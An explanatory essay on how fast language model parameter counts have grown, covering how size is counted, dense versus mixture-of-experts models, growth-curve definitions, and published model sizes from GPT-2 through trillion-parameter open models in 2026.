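# Is the growth of language model parameter counts faster than exponential, and when might it level off?

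## What is counted, and what faster than exponential growth means

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and it can write an essay or a working program by repeating that step. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers run a training procedure that adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters.

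That count rose very fast at the end of the 2010s. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, lists successive model sizes of 100 million parameters in 2018, then 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. GPT-3 itself had 175 billion. Some people who plotted such numbers concluded that model size was growing faster than exponentially. Whether they were right, and when the growth might level off, depends on the evidence, but also on what one counts, which models one includes, and what "faster than exponential" means.

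### Tokens, neurons and parameters

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often parts of words. For example, "tokenizer" might become "token" and "izer". *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. GPT-2's tokens come from a method that starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so common words get their own token and rare words take several. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

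Both models are transformers, the design behind most large language models since 2018. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width (1,600 in GPT-2). The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the passage, and a feed-forward part, which contains the artificial neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in the list by a separate parameter, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sum and sends the result on through more parameters. A single neuron therefore has thousands of parameters, each of which is roughly the strength of one connection.

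Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how the parameter count follows from the shape of the network. In the standard design the attention part of a layer needs 4 × width² parameters. The feed-forward part has 4 × width neurons, each with one incoming and one outgoing parameter for every number in the list, which makes another 8 × width². Leaving out some small terms:

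- parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²
- feed-forward neurons = 4 × layers × width

The number of parameters grows with the square of a model's width, while the number of neurons grows in proportion to width, so wider models have more parameters per neuron. The smallest GPT-2 version in the table below is the same size as the original GPT of 2018.

| Model | Layers | Width | Neurons | Parameters by the formula | Published parameters |
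|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 36,864 | 85 million | 117 million |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 1,600 | 307,200 | 1.47 billion | 1.54 billion |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 4,718,592 | 173.9 billion | 175 billion |

The neuron figure for GPT-2 matches that of its developer, OpenAI, whose *Language models can explain neurons in language models* came with a dataset covering "all 307,200 neurons". Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the number of layers doubled and the width grew 7.68 times. The number of neurons therefore grew about 15 times (2 × 7.68), and the number of parameters about 118 times (2 × 7.68²). The published totals give parameter growth of 113 to 117 times, depending on rounding. Parameters per neuron rose from about 4,800 in GPT-2 to nearly 37,000 in GPT-3.

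Anyone who says that networks grew a hundredfold between 2019 and 2020 is therefore talking about parameters. A good reason to prefer that count is that when Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of different shapes, the loss (how badly a network predicts unseen text) followed the number of parameters and barely depended on the shape. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 has only a third as many neurons as one with GPT-2's shape, but its loss was within 3% of the other's.

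Older statements about network growth often use neurons, though. In their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville estimated that the number of neurons in neural networks doubled roughly every 2.4 years, and they expected the trend to continue for decades. At that pace, a fifteenfold increase in neurons would take about nine and a half years, but OpenAI's models grew that much between its 2019 and 2020 papers. The textbook's rate can't be converted directly into a growth rate for parameters, because the number of parameters depends on how the extra neurons are arranged. Doubling a transformer's depth doubles its parameters, while doubling its width quadruples them.

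A model's parameter count can include or exclude its embedding table, which holds the starting list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This table makes up about 0.4% of the total in GPT-3 and about 5% in GPT-2, but about a third in the smallest GPT-2 version. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, while DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted it. *Predictable Scale* (2025) compared the two conventions and found that they give similar predictions near the models used for fitting, but that leaving the table out works better for extrapolation. The choice hardly affects counts for the largest models, but it affects measured growth more because the early models were small. From the original GPT's size to GPT-3, the increase is about 1,500 times by the published totals and 2,048 times without embeddings.

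### Dense models and mixtures of experts

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are dense models, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of a layer is divided into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects only a few of them to process each token. The size of such a model can therefore mean either its total parameters, which are all those it stores, or its active parameters, which are those it uses for one token.

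The total parameter count can be much larger than the active count. Replacing each feed-forward block in GPT-2 with 64 experts, and having the router choose one at a time, would raise the total from 1.5 billion to about 63 billion parameters by the formula above. The active count would stay at 1.5 billion (ignoring the router, which is tiny). The model would need 43 times the memory, but the computation per token would hardly change, because running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six.

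A chart that includes both kinds of model can therefore mislead. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 as ten times larger than any earlier "non-sparse" model, which excluded sparse models, those that leave some parameters idle. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found that size seemed to decline over time among the very largest language models in their dataset. Two early mixtures of experts, Switch and GShard, caused the apparent decline, and the trend was flat without them. Total parameters are the right count for questions about memory and perhaps about stored knowledge, while active parameters are a better guide to the compute needed to produce a token.

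### Four growth curves

Write $S(t)$ for size after $t$ years. Growth is exponential if size rises by the same factor every year, so that $\log S(t)$ is a straight line. The slope of that line is the growth rate, which is convenient to give in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Growth is superexponential if the slope itself keeps rising, or in symbols if

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\log S(t) > 0.$$

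Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth, in which size would become infinite at a definite date. Logistic growth starts nearly exponential and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. The table gives the sizes of four imaginary models in billions of parameters. All begin at 100 billion and double in the first year.

| Year | Exponential | Superexponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
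|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | no finite value | 300 |

The exponential column is $S = 100 \cdot 2^{t}$, which doubles every year for ever. The second derivative of its logarithm is zero.

The superexponential column is $S = 100 \cdot 2^{t(t+1)/2}$. The yearly factor is 2, then 4, then 8, so the count would reach 6,400 billion parameters in year 3. Growth would also be superexponential if the yearly factor rose only from 2.0 to 2.1 to 2.2, though this would be very hard to detect in noisy data.

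The hyperbolic column is $S = 200/(2-t)$. Its doubling time keeps halving: size reaches 200 after one year, 400 after a year and a half, and 800 after a year and three quarters, then grows without limit as year 2 approaches. Real models can't keep growing this way, so a hyperbola can describe their growth for a limited period at most.

The logistic column is $S = 400/(1+3^{\,1-t})$, which has a ceiling of 400 and reaches 360 in year 3. The first half of a logistic curve bends upward on an ordinary chart, so people sometimes mistake it for runaway growth. On a logarithmic chart the curve bends downward from the start, but at first the bend is too slight to see. When size is 1% of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate is still 99% of its early maximum. A long straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

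The first two rows of the table are not enough to distinguish the four curves. They cover a single interval, which gives a growth rate, but it takes at least two intervals to show whether that rate is changing.

### A fast trend, a jump and a rising rate

People use "faster than exponential" to describe several different patterns, including exponential growth that is just very fast. For example, the research group Epoch AI tentatively concluded in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* that the computation used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, or about ten-thousandfold in six years. This is exponential growth, which appears on a logarithmic scale as a straight line, here rising 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

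Another pattern is a single change of pace. In *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, Epoch AI found weak support, in a dataset it called biased and noisy, for a break in the growth of language models somewhere between 2016 and 2018. The doubling time fell from about a year and a half to between four and eight months. On a logarithmic scale, this gives two straight lines, the second steeper than the first. A smooth curve fitted to the whole period will bend upward, even though growth is exponential on either side of the break.

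Growth is superexponential in the strict sense only if its rate keeps rising, and a single increase in the rate leads to a very different forecast. Suppose size grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for five years and by 0.8 a year for the next five. If the rate now stays at 0.8, size will grow by another factor of 10,000 over the following five years. If the rate rises by the same amount again, to 1.4, size will grow by a factor of ten million. The past data are identical in both cases. The way to tell them apart is to split the period after the increase in half and check whether growth was faster in the second half.

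A one-time jump in size causes a similar confusion. GPT-3 was ten times larger than the 17-billion-parameter model before it, so a chart that ended with that jump in mid-2020 would seem to show growth accelerating. Data on later models is needed to tell whether it was.

### Typical models, record models and models in use

The remaining ambiguity is which models are counted. A trend line through many models describes the typical model in the dataset, so it depends on how the dataset was collected. Villalobos and colleagues gathered 238 notable systems and kept only the largest model from each paper. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with a median of about 2 billion. Under that rule, their paper counts once, at 175 billion. The trend line therefore describes typical flagship models and mostly leaves out the many smaller ones trained alongside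 them.

The size of the largest model ever trained is a different quantity. It never falls, and it can rise simply because more people are training models. To check whether a gap in their data could be chance, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the logarithm of model size follows a straight trend plus normally distributed scatter. If the scatter has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the largest of 10 models will on average lie about 1.5 orders of magnitude above the trend, and the largest of 100 about 2.5. Going from 10 models to 100 therefore raises the record about tenfold, even if the typical model is no larger.

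The size of the largest model in wide use can fall. A developer pays for computation every time someone asks a question, so it may replace a big model with a smaller one that works nearly as well, or train a very large model and never offer it to the public. Claims that growth will stop because larger models are too expensive or unnecessary are mostly about the size of models in use. That size has plateaued if it stops growing, or nearly stops, for a lasting period, even if developers are still training larger models in the laboratory. For mixture-of-experts models, a claim of a plateau also has to specify active or total parameters, since the active count can stay flat for years while the total keeps growing.

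## Published model sizes up to 2022

Determining whether growth was speeding up requires the sizes of many models over many years. Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published the first large collection in 2021, covering 139 machine learning systems since 1952. Epoch AI now hosts it. By 2022 Villalobos and colleagues had extended the collection to 238 systems and fitted trend lines to it. Most leading developers still published their parameter counts at the time, and when a paper omitted the number, it was usually easy to calculate from the architecture.

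### Two datasets and their trend lines

Neither collection is a random sample. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón chose systems they judged notable, based on citations, awards and historical importance. They noted that their selection was biased towards academic papers, papers in English, and papers that stated a parameter count, especially those about very large models built to test how large a model could be.

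The 2022 study had firmer rules and included a system only if it had more than 1,000 citations, widely accepted historical importance, a record result on a relevant benchmark, or use in an important setting such as a popular search engine. About 80% of the systems date from after 2010, so fewer than 50 come from the six decades before that.

Villalobos and colleagues then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of model size, a method called log-linear regression. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of size that the line accounts for.

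| Systems | Number | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022 | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | 0 | no trend | 0.00 |

Model size grew by about a quarter each year before 2018 and seven- or eightfold each year afterwards. After 2018, language models and the mixed category "other" grew fastest, vision models grew more slowly, and growth in the size of game-playing systems slowed.

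The low R² for the later period means that a model's date explained less than a third of the variation in size. Systems that came out within months of each other could differ in size by a factor of a thousand. With that much scatter, four years of data are enough to show that growth was fast, but it is very hard to tell from them whether the rate was still rising within that period. Straight lines on either side of 2018 can't show such a rise, because each line represents a constant rate.

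The selection rules may also have steepened the later line. Recent papers had little time to collect 1,000 citations, so recent systems had to qualify mostly in other ways, such as by setting a benchmark record. After GPT-3, one obvious way to set a record in language generation was to build a bigger model. Big models may therefore have been more likely to enter the later part of the dataset than the earlier part.

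### The parameter gap

The 2022 dataset contains many models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and 27 with more than 70 billion, but none in between. Derek Jones had pointed out this "parameter gap" a few months earlier in a Shape of Code blog post, *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models* (2022). If the models above the gap are a separate group, the rate of 0.9 is partly an artefact. A line through both groups rises steeply when a cluster of very large models appears in 2020, even if model sizes within that cluster don't increase over time.

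To test whether the gap could be due to chance, Villalobos and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 238 systems at the real dates, assuming a single trend with random scatter. In each simulation, they measured the widest empty stretch that had at least ten systems on each side. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000, but 10,000 runs are too few to establish such a small probability by counting, so the figure means little more than "very unlikely". The probability also depends on which systems are included, and was 2% for language models alone and 23% for the category "other".

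Splitting the data at the gap also causes a problem, because it sorts models by size, the quantity whose growth is in question. If the sizes of new models were always spread evenly across a wide band on a logarithmic chart, and the whole band rose by 0.9 a year, the models below a fixed line through the band would have a constant upper limit and a lower limit that rose by 0.9 a year. Their average would therefore rise by only 0.45 a year, as would the average of the models above the line.

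A single trend of 0.9 could therefore produce roughly the measured rate of 0.5 below the gap, so that rate is poor evidence that smaller models followed a separate, slower trend. The flat line above the gap is harder to explain this way, because its slope is estimated at between −0.4 and 0.2, which excludes 0.45. But that line is fitted to only 27 systems over about two years, and Villalobos and colleagues themselves warned that dividing so little data into three groups risks overfitting.

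Jones assumed that hardware caused the gap, since purpose-built machines would have memory for more parameters than rented ones. But Villalobos and colleagues found that most systems on both sides of the gap ran on types of chip that anyone could rent.

Villalobos and colleagues took another explanation, based on memory, more seriously. A single graphics chip (GPU) of the time could hold about 1 to 2 billion parameters during training, and a server with 8 or 16 of them could hold about 20 billion. To train larger models, developers generally had to split them across several servers, which takes a lot of engineering work. Once they had done that work, they had little reason to stop at 30 or 40 billion. The 20 billion limit matches where the gap in model sizes begins, but the practitioners the researchers consulted did not name it as a major factor in their decisions.

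Running a finished model involved a similar threshold, since one GPU could hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as a reason for limiting its model to 20 billion. Meta released a model with 175 billion parameters to widen access, although running it took 16 GPUs.

The best-supported explanation for the gap was competition. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text needed either a bigger model or a new idea. Groups with other aims, such as working with Arabic or Japanese text or developing a better algorithm, could keep their models small. However, Word2Vec, released in 2013, was also about ten times larger than earlier language models, and no gap followed, which weakens this explanation.

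The gap narrowed from a full order of magnitude after GPT-3 to 0.54 orders of magnitude by 2022, as new models appeared on both sides of it. Counting only the largest model in each paper also contributed to the gap, because it excluded a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter version of the Korean model HyperCLOVA. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was excluded because it did not meet the notability conditions. The gap is best read as the result of one large jump in 2020.

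### Rates between record models

The claim of faster-than-exponential growth was mostly about the largest models. One can test it by calculating the growth rate from each of a few well-known models to the next. The next table starts with a network from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015), trained on about a million characters of essays, and ends with Megatron-Turing, a dense model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

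| From | To | Years | Increase | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's network, May 2015 (3.5 million) | GPT-1, June 2018 (117 million) | 3.06 | 33 times | 0.5 |
| GPT-1 | GPT-2, February 2019 (1.5 billion) | 0.68 | 13 times | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-3, May 2020 (175 billion) | 1.28 | 117 times | 1.6 |
| GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing, October 2021 (530 billion) | 1.37 | 3 times | 0.35 |

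The growth rate rose once, held steady, and then fell, whereas superexponential growth requires a rate that keeps rising. The record parameter count then barely grew. PaLM, in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters, which is a growth rate of about 0.02 over the half-year after Megatron-Turing.

The first row is the weakest because Karpathy's network was a small demonstration for a blog post, and much larger ones existed in 2015. If the series started with the largest network of that year, growth up to 2018 would be slower than 0.5, and the rise in 2018 would be even sharper.

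The record-holder also depends on what counts as a language model. Villalobos and colleagues list Word2Vec at around 10 billion parameters in 2014 but treat it as an outlier. It stores a list of numbers for each word and does very little computation with them. If it is counted, the record barely moved from 2014 until early 2020, and then jumped. A series of records contains so few points that one such decision can change its whole shape.

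The trend also depends heavily on GPT-3, which came out only three and a half months after Microsoft's Turing-NLG, the previous record-holder at 17 billion parameters. The growth rate between the two is 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, which is why growth seemed to be accelerating in mid-2020. Without GPT-3, the rate is about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG and 0.9 from Turing-NLG to Megatron-Turing, which looks like fast exponential growth with a slight slowdown.

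A fairer test, which splits the period after the 2018 increase in half, shows that growth slowed among dense models. Turing-NLG came out in February 2020, almost exactly midway between GPT-1 and Megatron-Turing. The record parameter count grew by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year in the first half and by 0.9 in the second. GPT-3's exact size and date don't affect this result because it falls between the endpoints of the second half.

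### The case for acceleration

Linley Gwennap, a chip industry analyst who gave a keynote on AI trends at a processor conference every spring and autumn, reported a rising growth rate. In spring 2020 he said language models were growing about tenfold a year (McLellan, *Linley Processor Conference 2020 Keynote*, 2020). By October his figure had risen to 20-fold, with GPT-3 as the example (McLellan, *Linley Fall Processor Conference 2020*, 2020), and in April 2021 it was 40-fold (Frazzoli, *New AI architectures in the spotlight at Linley Spring Processor Conference 2021*, 2021).

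That is 1.0, then 1.3, then 1.6 orders of magnitude a year. Taken at face value, these rising rates meet the definition of superexponential growth, and they are the best contemporary evidence for it.

The record model size grew roughly fortyfold a year from 2018 to 2021, so the published sizes don't show faster-than-exponential growth. Size grew about 43-fold a year from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and about 41-fold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwennap's example in 2021 was Google's Switch, a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters released that January. From GPT-2 to Switch, size grew about 39-fold a year. Gwennap's estimates of the growth rate rose because the earlier ones were below the actual rate.

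Gwennap kept the figure of 40 times in April 2022, although he added that "bigger is not always better" (McLellan 2022, *Linley*). By November he had concluded that the largest trained models had essentially not grown for a year (Frazzoli 2022, *AI acceleration trends and updates from the 2022 Linley Fall Processor Conference*). He blamed the cost of hardware, because training GPT-3 took 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips for a month, and that many chips cost about $25 million. He expected that models would not grow further until better chips were available. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, the two best open-weight models at the end of 2024 had 123 and 70 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3.

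Data from a longer period make a better case for acceleration. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón estimated by eye that model size doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until 2016–2018, which is 0.15 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The trend line for 1952 to 2018 has a slope of only 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. Together with the rate of 0.9 after 2018, this suggests that the growth rate has risen at least twice in seventy years.

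On that scale, it's fair to call the growth faster than exponential. But the first rise in the growth rate is small and based on few data points, and nearly all of the acceleration comes from a single jump around 2018. No comparable break was found in 2011–2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods. The long-term trend is therefore a poor basis for expecting the growth rate to rise again within a few years.

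### Sparse models and demonstrations

The slowdown after 2020 also depends on leaving out mixtures of experts. In the same month as Megatron-Turing, Alibaba presented M6-10T, a mixture of experts with 10 trillion parameters. Gwennap cited it in spring 2022 as a sign that language models, as Frazzoli (2022) puts it in *Deep learning acceleration*, "keep growing at an impressive pace". If M6-10T replaces Megatron-Turing in the test above, the record for total parameters grew by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year in the first half and 1.7 in the second, so growth accelerated.

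The significance of this depends on how much the extra parameters contributed. A commenter on *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, an early call for help with Sevilla and Villalobos's dataset, argued that Switch and its predecessor GShard were visible outliers because their parameters were much "weaker" than those of dense models. The commenter's reason was that a parameter can hardly contribute to the result if the model doesn't use it for that input.

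The same objection applies to large tables of stored numbers, such as those in recommendation systems. The largest system in the 2021 dataset was a Facebook recommender with 12 trillion parameters, more than M6-10T. Its size is not evidence that Facebook had a more capable language model than GPT-3.

Benchmark results from the time support the objection. *Trillions of Parameters*, a look back at 2021 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Switch and the 1.75-trillion-parameter Chinese model WuDao 2.0, but notes that models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters still dominated the language leaderboards. It attributes this partly to the difficulty of processing more than a trillion parameters. Switch was designed to limit computation, and its best version made predictions about 66% faster than a model with a thirtieth of its parameters.

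Some of the largest parameter counts do not belong to finished models. BaGuaLu, a Chinese system for training mixture-of-experts models on a supercomputer, sometimes appears in lists of large models with 174 trillion parameters. According to The Decoder, the researchers' initial test trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters, and they also showed that the system could handle models of 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion. The largest figure therefore measures the machine's capacity. Plotting it next to GPT-3 compares an engineering demonstration with a working product and makes the growth curve bend sharply upward.

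Total parameter count is still a reasonable measure. Switch did store 1.6 trillion parameters, and the mixture-of-experts design remained in use long afterward. But a single trend line from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to Switch and M6-10T moves from dense models to mixture-of-experts models, and part of the rise comes from that change.

### Tests for a rising rate

No published study appears to have fitted a superexponential curve to parameter counts. The closest is a test on training compute in Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*. The paper compared a simple exponential with a hyperbola and two kinds of broken line, one with a change of slope and one that also allowed a jump. It used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to check how stable the results were.

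For all notable models, the hyperbola fit better than the simple exponential in 24% of the resamplings. Neither the hyperbola nor the broken lines fit reliably better than the exponential, and Epoch AI could not rule out some acceleration. The hyperbola never fit better for models that ranked among the ten largest by compute at release, or for language models, whether the test covered all notable ones or only the top ten.

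The compute for training a dense model, however, depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and developers can double either one without changing the other. The tests make hyperbolic growth in parameters less plausible, but they don't exclude it.

### From games to language

Parameter counts rose suddenly around 2018, at about the time that growth in the training compute of the largest AI systems slowed to roughly 4x per year, by Epoch AI's preferred estimate. Faster growth in compute therefore can't explain the rise. Developers must have been getting more parameters for the same amount of compute.

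The largest models of each period were largely built for different problems. *AI and Compute*, a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that the largest models of the early 2010s classified images, those of the middle of the decade played games, and those that followed the arrival of the transformer processed language.

Game-playing systems need a lot of compute but few parameters, because most of the compute goes into playing games to produce training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had fewer parameters than AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, although its training took nearly 100,000 times as much compute. Language models, by contrast, have many parameters for the compute they use. When the biggest training budgets moved from games to language, the largest parameter counts could therefore rise sharply even if budgets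 grew no faster than before.

Suppose, for illustration, that a given budget buys a thousand times more parameters in a language model than in a game-playing system, and that the industry takes two years to switch from game-playing systems to language models. The switch would add three orders of magnitude to the largest model size, or 1.5 per year. Growth would then fall back to the rate that rising budgets and changes in training allow, so a chart of the whole period would show a steep section between two gentler ones.

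The compute used for the ten largest language models at any time grew about tenfold a year overall between 2017 and 2024, but Epoch AI found that growth slowed around June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3. After that, compute grew about fivefold a year, similar to the rate for the largest AI systems of all kinds. The date of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 90% range from April 2019 to December 2021. This pattern is consistent with a catch-up in which language models started small and grew unusually fast until they were using the biggest budgets available.

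The move to language may not fully explain the growth. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón asked whether the cause was purely social, with researchers noticing that larger models worked better, or whether the transformer had made size more worthwhile. If the transformer permanently raised the benefit of size, growth could have stayed faster than it was before 2018, but at a constant rate. For the rate to keep rising, developers would have needed one such improvement after another, and the largest dense models after GPT-3 show no sign of that.

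## Published model sizes since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without giving its size, and Anthropic and Google have also kept the sizes of their leading models secret. Since then, most published sizes have been for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. The best of these models got smaller until late 2024. Sizes then rose, reaching 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026. The annual change ranges from shrinkage to tenfold growth, depending on the starting point and on whether one counts total or active parameters.

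### The fall to 2024

PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, appears to be the largest dense language model whose size has been published. Meta's largest open models had 65 billion parameters in February 2023 and 70 billion that July. A year later, Meta released Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion. In December 2024, Meta went back to 70 billion with Llama 3.3.

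How far model sizes fell depends on which of these models represents the end of 2024. Llama 3.1 was three quarters of PaLM's size, a decline of only 0.06 orders of magnitude a year. Llama 3.3 was about an eighth of PaLM's size, a decline of 0.33 a year. Epoch AI chose the two best open-weight models at the end of that year, which left out Llama 3.1, the largest one.

Most mixture-of-experts models with published sizes were modest in size during this period. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B had 47 billion total parameters in December 2023, and DeepSeek-V2 had 236 billion in mid-2024. Huawei described a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters, PanGu-Σ, in the same month that GPT-4 came out, but it did not become a leading model. The best open models therefore got smaller even though it was still possible to train larger ones.

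### Sparse models past a trillion

The trend changed in the last week of 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters. It was larger than Llama 3.1 but used less than a tenth as many parameters for each token. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reached a trillion parameters in July 2025 with the model described in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). DeepSeek (2026) reports 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro, released in April 2026.

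Moonshot AI set the current record three months later with K3, which its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Three days after that, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max. The version with open weights has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team.

Western developers have followed with smaller models. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion, according to *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (EconoTimes, 2026).

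| Released | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
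| July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% |

Total and active parameter counts diverged sharply only once, when leading open models changed from dense to sparse. Since then both counts have risen, though not in exact proportion, and the active share has stayed between 3% and 6% with no clear trend.

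GPT-3 was a single outlier in size when it came out, but by 2026 many developers had passed a trillion parameters, including Xiaomi (1.02 trillion) and Meituan (1.6 trillion). *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes a general move by Chinese developers from billions of parameters to trillions.

The best open model improved a great deal in three months without growing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a finished text predictor to carry out tasks well. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) that this raised the model's score on a combined benchmark index from about 44 to 55. But Huxiu also reports that Moonshot plans to make its next flagship larger, and Mistral has hinted at larger models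 too.

### Unreleased models and executives' figures

The table omits Behemoth, the largest model Meta has described. When Meta announced the Llama 4 family in April 2025, it said Behemoth was still in training and had nearly 2 trillion total parameters, with 288 billion active. Meta used it to help train Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion total parameters and 17 billion active. Press reports that spring and summer described delays and disappointing results, and Meta never released Behemoth.

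Behemoth shows that a company could train a model of its size by early 2025, but its developer shelved it and it never came into general use. It has the most active parameters of any disclosed sparse model, far more than any model in the table.

Elon Musk has said that models from his company xAI have 1.5 trillion and 2 trillion total parameters. His statements are weaker evidence than published weights, whose parameters outsiders can count, and neither figure exceeds K3's total.

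### Checking the published counts

Press figures for these models often conflict, but the dimensions in a model card are usually enough to settle the matter. The card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 92 of which contain 896 experts each. An expert in K3 receives a list of 3,584 numbers and has 3,072 neurons. In this type of expert, each neuron has three parameters for every number in the list, two incoming and one outgoing. That gives:

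- parameters per expert = 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million
- all experts = 33 million × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion
- experts chosen for one token = 33 million × 16 × 92 ≈ 49 billion

The card lists 104 billion active parameters, which leaves about 55 billion for the parts that every token passes through, such as attention. Adding those to the experts' parameters gives 2.78 trillion, consistent with the published total.

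An early article from DeepLearning.AI, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, put the active parameter count at about 50 billion, less than half the true figure. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives the same number, but the result is too low because the calculation assumes the whole model consists of experts.

By the same arithmetic, doubling the number of experts in each layer would raise K3's total to about 5.5 trillion parameters and barely change its active count. But K3.1 Pro already takes up about 5.6 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of at least 64 accelerator chips.

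Press reports gave Qwen3.8-Max either 2.4 or 3.5 trillion parameters. Qwen's card describes the model that Qwen3.8-Max is based on. It has 92 layers with 512 experts each, and each expert has 2,048 neurons that receive 8,192 numbers. By the same method, the experts contain 2.37 trillion parameters. A total of 3.5 trillion would require another trillion outside the experts, which the listed dimensions rule out, so 2.4 trillion is the right figure.

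Smaller discrepancies come from add-on parts. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro, while NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives 1.65 trillion for the August release. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, DeepSeek's own card for that release lists 1.7 trillion. The difference probably comes from an attached module that NVIDIA mentions for speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking them. The difference is less than 0.03 orders of magnitude, too small to matter for most growth rates.

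### Growth rates from different starting points

Each growth rate in the next table is measured from an earlier model to Kimi K3 in July 2026. The rates differ only in the starting model and in whether they are based on total or active parameters.

| Starting model | Years to K3 | Total parameters, orders of magnitude per year | Active parameters, orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, January 2021 (1.6 trillion total) | 5.5 | 0.04 | not compared |
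| PaLM, April 2022 (540 billion, dense) | 4.3 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 (405 billion, dense) | 2.0 | 0.42 | −0.30 |
| Mistral Large 2, July 2024 (123 billion, dense) | 2.0 | 0.69 | −0.04 |
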